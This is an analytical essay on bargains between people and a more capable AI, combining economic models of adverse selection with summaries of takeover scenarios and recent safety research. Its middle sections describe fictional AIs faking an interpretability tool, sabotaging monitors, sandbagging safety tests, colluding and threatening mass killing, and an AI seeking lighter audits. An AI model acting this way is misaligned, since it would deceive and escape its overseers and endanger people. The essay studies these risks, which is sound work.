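# Deals with a more capable AI whose long-run costs people cannot evaluate

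## What is a deal whose costs one side cannot evaluate?

Parties to a bargain often differ in how well they understand it. The seller of a house knows more about its roof than the buyer does, and a surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient. Societies have built inspections, warranties, licences and courts to make such bargains tolerable. Writers on AI safety worry that these safeguards might fail when an AI system more capable than the people it deals with offers them something they want in return for resources, freedom to act or lighter supervision. People can read every term and check that the benefit is real, but they cannot work out where the terms will lead in twenty years, and the AI can. Even if both sides agree freely and keep every promise, people can still end up with far less say over their own affairs than they would have accepted had they foreseen the result.

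In a hypothetical deal, an AI offers a government a cure for Alzheimer's disease. In return, it asks for a ten-year lease on a large data centre, a budget that it spends itself, open network access, and yearly audits instead of the current continuous ones. Each request has an innocent reason. The search for drugs takes a lot of computing, laboratories charge for the experiments the AI orders, the medical literature is online, and continuous audits slow the work down. The AI describes the terms accurately and means to keep them.

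### The basic terms

A *concession* is anything people give up in a deal. In the lease, they give up compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. In the budget, they give up money and the decisions on how to spend it. Network access lets the AI deal with people and machines outside the building. By changing the audits, people give up oversight. If auditors come every January, a change in the AI's behaviour in February could go unnoticed for eleven months.

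A party's *leverage* is what it can withhold, or the harm it can do to the other side, if bargaining fails. The AI can withhold the cure, and the country can withhold the building, the electricity and the permission to operate. The country can also interrupt the AI halfway through a plan, as long as its auditors watch continuously. So the country is giving up leverage as part of this deal.

Whether a deal has left the country better off depends on the point of comparison, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes two. The *no-interaction baseline* is how well off a party would be if the two sides had never met. For the country, that means living with Alzheimer's disease and keeping its data centre. The *disagreement point* is how well off a party would be if bargaining failed now. On the day of the first offer both measures are equal, say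 100. By year eight the country has closed care homes, let its own research groups go and come to rely on the AI to manufacture the drug, so its disagreement point has fallen to, say, 80. A sensible government would therefore sign a renewal on harsher terms worth 90, although the country would have had 100 if it had never met the AI. Mohseni derives from a bargaining model that such an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one below where it began.

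*Unequal foresight* means that one party can predict the long-run consequences of the terms far better than the other. The seller of a used car may know something about the engine that the buyer does not, but foresight can be unequal even when both parties have the same facts. When a grandmaster offers a beginner a free rook, the beginner can see the whole board and still not realize that taking the rook loses the game in twelve moves. The extreme case is *unawareness*, which means not having thought of a possible consequence at all. Officials who suspect that the AI might drive domestic computing firms out of business can estimate how likely that is, but they can't estimate how likely the AI is to become the grid operator's largest customer if that possibility never occurs to them.

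### A benefit that people can test and a cost that they cannot

Doctors can test the cure. They give it to one group of patients and a placebo to another, measure memory in both, and within some years they know whether it works. They agree beforehand on what counts as success, and they have earlier trials to compare with. If the drug fails, the country can call off the deal.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One long-run cost of a deal with a more capable AI could be that a country loses some of this ability in many places at once. An energy ministry might find that it can't revise its plans because a data centre's supply contracts fix them. An audit office might sign off on a yearly report that none of its staff could have challenged. Neither event is a disaster, and no one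 keeps a record that would let anybody add up such losses.

The loss also becomes visible late. Chin and colleagues include lagging indicators among the ways control fails, because these indicators change only after the thing they measure has changed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about armed forces, where human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority. The paper lists finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as research still to be done. Nobody has yet agreed on which outcome to measure. The country also has no comparison case, since it cannot observe what would have happened without the deal, and no earlier country has leased a data centre to a more capable AI.

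Doctors can also stop after a failed drug trial, but a country that experiments with giving up control might not be able to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. By that definition, most of the ten years could be harmless. The important question is whether the country can still, in practice, take back in year ten what it gave away in year one, and a trial of the drug gives no information about that.

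The cost may be close to zero. But a ministry weighing the deal will have an estimate of the patients saved and no estimate of the control lost, so it could easily assume that loss is zero.

### Fraud, coercion, breach and drift

People often confuse this problem with four others. One is *fraud*, where the country signs because of a false statement. That would be the case if the cure did not work, or if the AI had understated how much electricity it would draw, but in the example every statement is true. Silence is harder to classify. A minister may ask the AI outright whether the country will regret the deal, though the minister cannot ask about a consequence they are unaware of. The AI could decline to answer, give an honest probability that nobody in the ministry can check, or give a true answer to a question that the minister framed too narrowly. None of these responses is a lie, though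 some would call the silence deceptive. Whether uninformed consent binds anybody is a separate question.

*Coercion* works through threats, and a rough test for it is whether refusing would leave a side worse off than if the two had never interacted. An AI that threatened to shut down the country's hospitals unless it got the data centre would be putting the country in that position to get its agreement. A country that turns down the cure carries on as before. Patients' families will feel enormous pressure to accept, but that pressure comes from the disease. The test is less clear in year eight, when refusal leaves the country worse off than at the start even though nobody has threatened anything.

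The AI in the example moves out of the data centre on the agreed day. By then the country may depend on its work, and the AI may have used its money and network access, as the terms allow, to rent computing elsewhere. None of this is a *breach*, or broken promise. If the AI had stayed in the data centre into year eleven, the country could at least have pointed to the clause it broke.

People can lose influence to AI through drift, which requires no agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI could cause this loss without any coordinated power-seeking, because replacing people with AI weakens the feedback that keeps institutions attentive to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same erosion happening through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Unlike drift,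 a deal has a date, a text and a signature, so somebody can refuse it or amend a clause at a known moment. After the signature, though, the loss of influence may look just like drift.

### Why assume an honest AI?

Real offers might include lies or threats. This section leaves them out because they have remedies, at least in outline: investigators can look for false statements, governments can refuse to give in to threats, and contracts can penalize breach. If these remedies all worked perfectly, the deal over the cure would pass every check, and the country could still lose by it. If so, honesty, reliability and enforcement are not enough to make an AI system's offers safe. The honest, voluntary, fully performed deal is the hardest case because unequal foresight alone could still do damage, and because the damage would be hard to notice without a clause that the AI broke or a particular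 day on which the harm happened.

People often commit to things they can't fully foresee, such as marriages, mortgages and currency unions, and an honest partner who keeps promises is most of what anyone could ask for. Being unable to foresee everything is therefore no reason to refuse a deal. The AI's offer differs from a marriage, where neither spouse can see twenty years ahead, because the AI can see that far and it proposed the terms.

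### Which premises hold today?

The worry depends on three premises: the AI acts as if it had goals of its own, its *alignment* (the degree to which its goals match those of the people it deals with) is imperfect, and it predicts the consequences of the terms better than those people do. Like Mohseni, we attribute goals to systems based on what they reliably do, without making any claim about their inner states. If an AI turns out to be a mere tool, the other party to the deal is whoever controls it, and much of the problem still applies to that person or company.

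The evidence from 2026 on AI goals is mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or in another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94 per cent of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a mock competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Entries written for an outcome that the model ranked high beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after the model was simply urged to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time. These models have preferences that they don't work to satisfy, which is much weaker than having a goal such as acquiring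 a data centre. However, the outcomes on offer were lives saved and public policies, and the experiment did not offer the models compute or autonomy.

Models sometimes protect a goal they have been given. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) discusses tests in which a model resorts to blackmail to serve a goal in its instructions. In the paper's own experiments, on a single model, the model leaned more towards the harmful act when the goal was more important and more towards refusal when the harm was more severe. An agent with goals would behave this way, but here the experimenters had supplied the goal.

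The second premise is better supported. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. But misbehaviour in one task is weaker evidence that a model has the kind of lasting aim that would make a ten-year lease worth having.

AI has quickly come to predict about as well as professional forecasters, though it is too early to say that it predicts better. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of luck,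 down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

To judge a deal, the country also has to make a harder sort of forecast, comparing what would happen if it signed with what would happen if it did not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts quoted there thought the systems still trailed the top human forecasters. The wide gap in foresight assumed in the example is therefore a projection, but the trend makes it a reasonable one to plan for.

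Calling the arrangement a deal also assumes that the AI would trade with people, when an AI that strong might simply take what it wanted. People are sometimes said not to trade with ants for the same reason, but Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, calls that explanation broadly wrong. Even if it were right about ants, an AI that runs in other people's buildings on other people's electricity could have reason to buy space and power from them.

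Nobody has yet reported an AI bargaining for itself on anything like this scale. In the nearest case, people made the offer to the AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, along with up to $4,000 in donations to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to raise the objection with Fish did. The larger danger is a loss of control. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, found early in the year that AI systems could not yet cause one. ASIS International reports that expert opinion on whether they ever will ranges from "implausible"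 to likely enough to take seriously.

### Who signs?

The people making such a deal could be a single user, a firm or a state. A user who lets an assistant read and answer all their mail makes a small deal of this kind, and can usually revoke it the same day. A firm might give an AI control of its purchasing budget in return for lower costs. In the example, a state signs because it controls audit rules and drug approvals. But open network access gives the AI a way to reach machines in every country, and no one is entitled to agree to that on behalf of humanity.

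Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level, which matters for judging the deal afterwards. The ministry that negotiated the lease may gain influence through its direct access to the AI, while voters, patients and neighbouring states lose some. Whether "people" have lost control then depends on which people are meant.

It is also unclear who the agreement would bind on the AI's side. Transformer raises the possibility that an agreement with one chat instance does not bind other instances of the same model. Before signing, the government would want to know whether a copy in another data centre, or next year's version, counts as the same party.

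## What would a handover of control by agreement look like?

The lease in exchange for a cure is a single deal, but several writers have imagined a whole handover, from the first useful service to the day when people can no longer take anything back. Their stories include treaties, trade and working cures, so we can read each one as a series of exchanges and ask who offered what, who accepted, and how long people could still have changed their minds. In almost all of them, the handover depends on a lie or a threat, which usually comes well before the part that looks most like a deal.

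### A treaty between two AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By October 2027, OpenBrain depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. Its safety researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and they ask a committee of company leaders and government officials to stop using it. DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, one of the scenario's two, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

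The committee could still reverse that vote a week later, but Agent-4 uses the time to design a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. In November Agent-5 shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy, such as running power plants more efficiently, lobbying the government and winning the arms race. The committee grants the autonomy and keeps the monitoring system, which Agent-5 largely designed and is trying to sabotage. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President refuses because America is winning.

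By December the most powerful officials consult Agent-5 for hours every day and would hate to lose it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons and promises them better ones, while the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. The commanders overcome their discomfort at removing human oversight. Both governments also create special economic zones where the AI plans production and the usual rules do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for the pay.

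The treaty comes in 2029. The AIs propose that each country retire its own system and adopt a common successor, Consensus-1, whose stated purpose is to make both countries flourish. International monitors watch as America installs it on every chip that had run Agent-5. But the two AIs have built their own goals into it. Under Consensus-1, people get cures for most diseases, and poverty ends. In early 2030 it gets permission to build where people live, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

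People had their last chance to keep control more than a year before the treaty. By the time it was signed, the two AIs had already agreed to back each other against people, and the treaty mainly settled how they would share power. The monitors could check which program the chips were running, but they could not tell from that what the program would do later.

In the story, the decisive step came in November 2027 and depended on fraud. Agent-5 had built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gave accurate results in every test case but then falsely reported that Agent-5's own thoughts were harmless. A safety case made before Agent-5's public release correctly showed that it would always refuse malicious requests from users, but didn't cover what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative.

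In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, ask each one about its earlier research and catch them in contradictions, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. This works because Agent-4 lied, but researchers who questioned an honest AI about a bad deal would find no contradictions.

### Earth for people, space for the AIs?

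The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, helped develop a sequel in 2026 that changes two assumptions. The leading American company now has two competitors close behind it, and Agent-4 fights its shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI, Deep-2. In November 2027, Agent-4 releases its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to run.

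Agent-4 then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering them the technology and weapons to keep pace with the United States if they run it on their national data centres. It promises that they will be able to see everything it does and shut it down if it stops serving them. The United States makes a rival offer to share 15 per cent of its AI compute among countries that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, reject the American offer and begin giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks.

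At this point each government can still switch off Agent-4 on its own machines. But Agent-4 is secretly helping criminals and terrorists, and some governments use it in police work, where it quickly reduces crime. As international tension rises, many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

In December, after an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, Agent-4 and Deep-2 start to bargain. They put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, so they would rather settle. They contact Elara-3 rather than a government. Elara-3 is an American AI that is loyal to its makers in this scenario, and they tell it that they are ready to use conventional and biological weapons if necessary. Under the settlement, Elara-3 keeps Earth. Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 holds the last quarter on behalf of the United States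 and its allies, and the terms reserve nothing for the rest of humanity.

Elara-3 reports all this to the White House, which accepts the deal. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty, which a new AI, again called Consensus-1, will enforce. The treaty could still collapse until the end of 2028. By then Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips, and people have no obvious way to take back control. They eventually settle the galaxies, but three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them.

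The White House comes closer to informed consent than anyone else in these stories, because it knows the terms and has an honest adviser. But it faces a threat of mass killing, so the deal is coercion by the test in the first section. It is also hard to say how much the White House gave away, because an administration trying to avert a war has no way to judge the value of three-quarters of the universe and would probably make little effort to.

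According to the sequel's commentary, other leaders go along with Consensus-1 because they believe the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs are far cleverer than they are, and because they have few options besides war. Their agreement therefore results partly from unequal foresight and partly from concealment.

### Gifts from an AI that has already won

In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Growiec (2025) tells a story in which an AI called OnionAI takes control first and becomes generous afterwards. OnionAI gives wrong answers in its safety tests so that it looks only moderately dangerous. The company's managers discuss this possibility and decide two days later to release the model anyway, passing up people's last chance to simply say no. Once online, OnionAI copies itself to 1,442 locations in 112 countries and starts sabotaging rival laboratories.

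OnionAI announces itself only at this point. It stops the world's wars, gives the authorities the names of people in organized crime and promises to grant everybody's wishes. In July 2030 people fight back by cutting the internet links between Europe and North America and burning data centres, and OnionAI temporarily loses about a third of its compute.

Some of what follows looks like trade. Research institutes run clinical trials for OnionAI and get working cancer drugs, and workers take easy, well-paid jobs in its companies. A newspaper in the story observes that the AI does everything it announces but also many things it never mentions. OnionAI later puts medical nanorobots into the food supply without asking and tells people afterwards. In May 2034 it uses them to kill 85 per cent of the population, and in August 2036 it orders the deaths of the rest.

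Turning down the jobs and the drugs would not have given anyone their control back, so this isn't a handover by agreement. The story is more useful for judging what good behaviour proves. After a year and a half of it, one character who had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 90 per cent lowers that estimate to about 30. People in *AI 2027* also grow more trusting with every quiet week, and they are wrong because the AI is biding its time. Growiec's AI, by contrast, sincerely believes that it is serving humanity. Its good record gives nobody any warning that it will later conclude that the survivors of a painless cull would be better off.

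### Two older stories

The offer in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is more honest than most newer ones. Robots arrive in a town and offer to do everybody's work for free. They say openly that their purpose is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. People accept. The robots take over one job after another, then stop people from doing anything that might be dangerous, and finally operate on the brains of those who resist. People had heard the terms before they accepted, but they did not see how much "guard from harm" could cover. The robots knew how much it covered because they had already done the same on other planets.

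In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people have already handed the running of the world economy to four Machines when small faults start to appear. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the faults on purpose, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence, and that they keep quiet about it because the truth would hurt people. The head of the world government finds this horrible, while Calvin finds it wonderful. She has a case, since the Machines do look after people well, but people can no longer choose a different arrangement.

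### Losing control with nobody to bargain with

Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, which the first section contrasted with a deal, describes a similar outcome without a negotiator. Institutions attend to people's interests partly because they need people. Governments depend on their citizens' taxes, work and cooperation, and companies depend on employees and customers. As AI takes over the work, firms also hand over decisions, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and the state becomes efficient but no longer responds to voters.

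In this version, control passes to AI through many separate decisions, without anyone making an offer. A manager replaces a team with software because a competitor has done so, and a ministry lets an AI draft its rules because that is quicker. Each of them could have decided otherwise at the time, but nobody can identify the last point at which society as a whole could have.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when a gradual handover would become irreversible. In this account, people keep voting and passing budgets after the real decisions have moved to AI systems. Meanwhile, public bodies lose the staff who could have objected, such as economists who can forecast slow-moving risks but are repeatedly pulled off that work to handle emergencies. In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away,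 or 25 to 35 years with remedies such as formal channels for contesting an AI's decisions. These figures are weak evidence about timing because they are not based on observations of any institution.

A negotiator could reach the same result sooner by asking first for the concessions that matter most. The table compares this version with the others.

| Story | What people get | What they give up | Who agrees | Last chance to go back | Lies or force |
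|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Lead over China, wealth, cures, peace | Oversight, military control, land | Company and government committee, then both governments | About December 2027 | Lies throughout, then killing |
| The 2026 sequel | Weapons and technology, then peace | Compute, military control, three-quarters of space | Host governments, then the White House | End of 2028 | Secrecy and a threat of war |
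| Growiec | Peace, jobs, cancer drugs | Everything, before any offer | Nobody | Before release in 2030 | Lies first, then killing |
| Williamson | Free labour and safety | Work and freedom of action | Householders | Before the robots run the town | Force against those who resist |
| Asimov | A well-run economy | The final say over the future | People who adopted the Machines | Unclear | Concealment |
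| Kulveit and colleagues | Cheaper and faster services | Institutions' dependence on people | Managers, officials and customers, separately | No single date | Neither needed at first |

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička finds this implausible because new technology has repeatedly provoked organized opposition, from the Luddites who broke machines to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened *reactance*, and an AI that people find controlling could provoke it on a large scale.

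The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Communist Party tightly controls it in China, so Jedlička expects countries to follow different paths and doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and worldwide. The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which hopes and fears about advanced AI become strong enough to change how people develop or govern it, possibly before the AI exists.

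Kulveit and colleagues' paper already contains part of an answer, because it assumes that a security apparatus equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Jedlička thinks the paper deals with conflict too briefly, but concedes that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before an uprising interrupted it, that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest and steer it. Jedlička also doesn't specify when resistance would win. The critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to expect that people would end up in control.

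People should find it easier to organize against a deal than against drift, but a deal also creates people who want to keep it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI, and a working cure could produce such a bloc quickly. Anyone campaigning to end the lease on the data centre would be opposing the interests of Alzheimer's patients and their families. In *AI 2027*, the early investors in the special economic zones are trillionaires by late 2029, and other countries are easily persuaded to open zones of their own.

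### What can a story prove?

A detailed scenario can show that its steps are consistent and that the people involved have reasons to act as they do, but not that it is likely. Vivid detail can make it seem likelier than it is. If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a one in six chance of happening. Other scenarios might also end in a loss of control, so the overall chance of losing control can be higher than the chance of any one scenario.

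Writers also choose between branches for reasons unrelated to probability. The deal in the 2026 sequel holds largely because a lasting deal was easier to model than a world war. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next and throwing away drafts until they had one they found plausible. They describe much of it as guesswork. This is a sensible way to look for a coherent story, but it doesn't show how likely that story is.

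*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard that requires separate evidence for each step. It is easy to find evidence that people delegate important decisions to AI, but this does little to show whether they could reverse course. They may have kept the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the scenarios with a hostile ending, people can't reverse course because the AI kills them, so these scenarios don't show whether an agreement alone could have prevented a reversal.

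One test is to remove the lies and threats from each story and see how much of it could still happen. Growiec's story would end at once, because an honest OnionAI would have failed its safety tests. In the sequel, the White House would have had no reason to give up most of space. Williamson's story could still happen almost to the end. So could gradual disempowerment, although nobody in it agrees to a handover.

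Much of *AI 2027* would also happen with an honest AI, including the race with China, the officials who can't do without their adviser, and the investors and workers in the special economic zones. The grant of autonomy in November 2027 probably would not. If anyone on the committee had asked, an honest Agent-5 would have had to admit that it served Agent-4. The committee had already split 6–4 over circumstantial evidence, so after that admission it would have been very unlikely to give Agent-5 control of the power plants.

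## How can a deal that both sides accept leave one side worse off?

The usual argument for voluntary exchange is that a deal both sides accept must benefit both. If a house is worth $280,000 to its owner and $320,000 to a buyer, any price in between leaves both better off, and either can refuse a price that doesn't. Nobody else has to inspect the sale, because their agreement is enough evidence that both gain. By the same reasoning, the country and the AI must both gain from exchanging a data centre lease for a cure, since otherwise one of them would have refused.

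The argument that both sides gain from any deal they accept assumes that each can judge its own gain. If one side can't, its acceptance shows only that it expected to gain. A country that overestimates the cost of some concessions and underestimates the cost of others will lose out in the long run if the other side can tell which estimates are too low and agrees mainly to those deals. Without that selection, its errors might roughly cancel out.

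### The used-car problem

Economists call this *adverse selection*, which Akerlof (1970) explained with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. An owner knows whether a car is good, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

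In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The average car is also worth less to a buyer than the price at every other price, so even if no seller lies, nobody buys a car, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

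Sometimes the customer knows more than the seller. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 found it so hard to buy medical insurance. As premiums rose, healthy people stopped applying, and insurers were left with those who had good reason to expect to make a large claim.

### Most people bid too much

Akerlof's buyers understand their position and stay out of the market, but most of the real people in an experiment by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman did not (described in Thaler's *The Winner's Curse*, 1988). Each subject played a firm that wanted to buy another firm, the target. The target's shares were worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, depending on the result of an oil exploration project. The buyer had to bid before the result came in, but the target would know it when deciding whether to accept. Whatever the shares were worth,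 they would be worth 50 per cent more under the buyer's management, and the target would accept any bid at or above their current value.

The typical subject reasoned that the shares were worth $50 on average to the target and $75 to the buyer, so a bid between the two should make a profit. But the target accepts a bid of $60 only when the shares are worth $60 or less to it. In those cases they are worth an average of $30 to the target and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average. The buyer loses an average of a quarter of any bid that succeeds, so the best bid is zero. More than 90 per cent of subjects bid something, and a majority bid between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for money.

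Practice barely helped. Thaler reports a later study in which 69 business students played the game 20 times for money, learning after each round what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly over the last few rounds.

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) removed the seller from the task to test whether people fail because they don't think about what the seller knows. Subjects chose a bid and then one of 100 face-down cards on a screen, under the same rules, and many still bid too much. Charness and Levin conclude that people find it hard to reason about what an event would imply before it has happened. When the task became a choice between simple lotteries, which spared people that step, about 80 per cent chose correctly. Officials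 who had the odds laid out in this way might do much better than officials working from an average.

### What should people ask for?

In a deal with an AI, people are the sellers, and the AI, as the better-informed buyer, picks out the concessions that cost people most. Suppose the long-run cost of a concession, *c*, is equally likely to be any value between $0 and $100 billion. Only the AI can work out *c*. The AI makes better use of the concession than people do, so it gains 1.5*c*. People know all of this except *c*, and they ask for $50 billion, the average cost.

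The AI accepts only if 1.5*c* is at least 50, which means *c* is at least 33.3. The costs of the deals that go ahead therefore range from 33.3 to 100, with an average of 66.7. People receive 50, so they lose 16.7 on average. The AI gains an average of 100 and pays 50, which leaves it 50 better off. Together the two sides are 33.3 better off, so anyone who measured only the total would call the deal a success.

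To find a safe price, suppose people ask for *P*. The AI accepts when *c* is at least 2*P*/3, so the average cost of an accepted deal is halfway between 2*P*/3 and 100, which is *P*/3 + 50. People break even on average only when this equals *P*, at *P* = 75. Above 75, they gain on average from each deal but make fewer deals as the price rises. Their best price is 112.5, which is more than the concession could cost. The AI then accepts a quarter of the time, and people gain an average of 25 per accepted deal.

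This depends on the AI gaining more when people lose more. If the concession were always worth 60 to the AI, it would accept a price of 50 every time, and people would break even on average. If the AI cared enough about people's losses that its gain was 100 minus *c*, it would accept only when *c* was 50 or less, and people would gain 25 on average. Acceptance is therefore evidence of a low cost if the AI is well aligned and of a high cost if it is badly aligned. Renting out floor space may be close to the case where the AI's gain is fixed. Giving up control is probably closer to the original example, because the AI gains the decisions that people lose.

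### Should people refuse to trade at all?

If the AI's acceptance is a warning, perhaps people should never deal with it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a theorem to this effect about traders who dislike risk and have already made every exchange that could benefit them all. The traders then receive private information, and they agree about how to interpret information of that kind. This can't lead to further trade if everybody knows that everybody finds the trade acceptable, knows that the others know this, and so on. The only remaining reason to trade would be to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence against making it.

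In Milgrom and Stokey's example, two people consider a one-dollar bet after seeing different clues, and each believes they have a two-thirds chance of winning. If they think no further, both accept. But each can work out which clues would have led the other to refuse. Once they rule those out, both would accept only if the odds were even, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly turns the bet down.

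The theorem does not apply to the deal over the cure because the two sides have not already made every useful exchange. The AI would be trading a cure the country lacks for a data centre it lacks itself. This gives the AI an innocent reason to trade, so the country would be wrong to treat the offer as only a bet.

That explanation accounts for the lease, but perhaps not for the yearly audits. Suppose the country offers to keep the continuous audits and compensate the AI for the delay they cause, and the AI would still give up something valuable to have yearly ones. The exchange then no longer explains the request, and officials should suspect that the clause is worth more to the AI than it appears.

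### Why not just ask?

An honest AI should be easier to deal with than a used-car seller, because people can ask it what *c* is. Even a refusal to answer would be informative. If people assume that a silent AI is hiding an average cost, an AI whose request would cost them only 5 will say so to get a lower price. The remaining silent cases then have higher costs on average, so people raise their estimate of the cost when an AI stays silent. That gives an AI whose request would cost 60 a reason to speak too. This continues until only an AI whose request would cost 100 has nothing to gain by speaking.

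Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument of this kind in 1981 about sellers who can prove how good their products are. Lecture notes from MIT call it the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. A useful rule that follows is to treat a refusal to answer as the worst possible answer. People would have to take the AI's forecast on trust, without such proof, but the AI in the example is honest.

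The argument also requires people to notice what the AI hasn't mentioned. Officials who don't realize the lease might affect the electricity grid won't ask about the grid, and they won't infer anything from the AI not mentioning it. They could ask whether there is anything else they should know, but an honest AI could reply that there are thousands of things, and the officials would then have to say which kind they meant.

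### When the worst case is missing

The safe price of 75 depends on knowing that the cost can't exceed 100. Suppose the cost can reach 1,000, through some consequence that nobody on the human side has thought of, and that every value up to 1,000 is equally likely. The ministry accounts for adverse selection but still believes the limit is 100, so it asks for 75. The AI accepts whenever the cost is at least 50. The average cost of an accepted deal is then 525, so people lose 450 on average.

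| People ask for | AI accepts if the cost is at least | People's average result per deal if the maximum is 100 | People's average result per deal if the maximum is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | −16.7 | −466.7 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | −450 |
| 112.5 | 75 | +25 | −425 |
| 750 | 500 | No deal | 0 |

The break-even price is always three-quarters of the maximum, so it can only be as accurate as people's idea of the worst case. A single acceptance would not surprise them, but over many deals they might notice that something was wrong, because the AI would accept a price of 75 about 95 per cent of the time instead of the half they expected.

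Even a suspicion that the maximum could be higher would have protected the officials. If they gave the higher maximum a 10 per cent chance, every price below 750 would lose money on average. Below 150, losses on the few very costly deals would outweigh any gains on the ordinary ones, and above 150 the AI would accept only the costly ones. The officials should therefore refuse, or ask for at least 750. They would lose the ordinary deals, including some good ones, but avoid a loss of 450. This is the practical difference between being unsure and being unaware. Piermont argues more generally that unawareness produces distinctive patterns of choice, so no model based on uncertainty will capture it, however complex.

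### Would the better-informed side speak up?

Economists have studied contracts in which one party has thought of more possibilities than the other. Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, considers an insurer and a homeowner who has never thought about tsunamis. If the policy mentions tsunamis, the homeowner has to guess how likely they are. Otherwise, she discovers only after the flood that she has no cover. Filiz-Ozbay shows that there is always an equilibrium (neither side would do better by acting differently, given what it believes) in which the insurer tells her nothing new.

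If an insurance policy lists every danger a buyer can think of, a clause excluding anything not listed will seem to her to exclude nothing. A deal with an AI could similarly reserve all rights not listed in the agreement, and officials would overlook that clause for the same reason.

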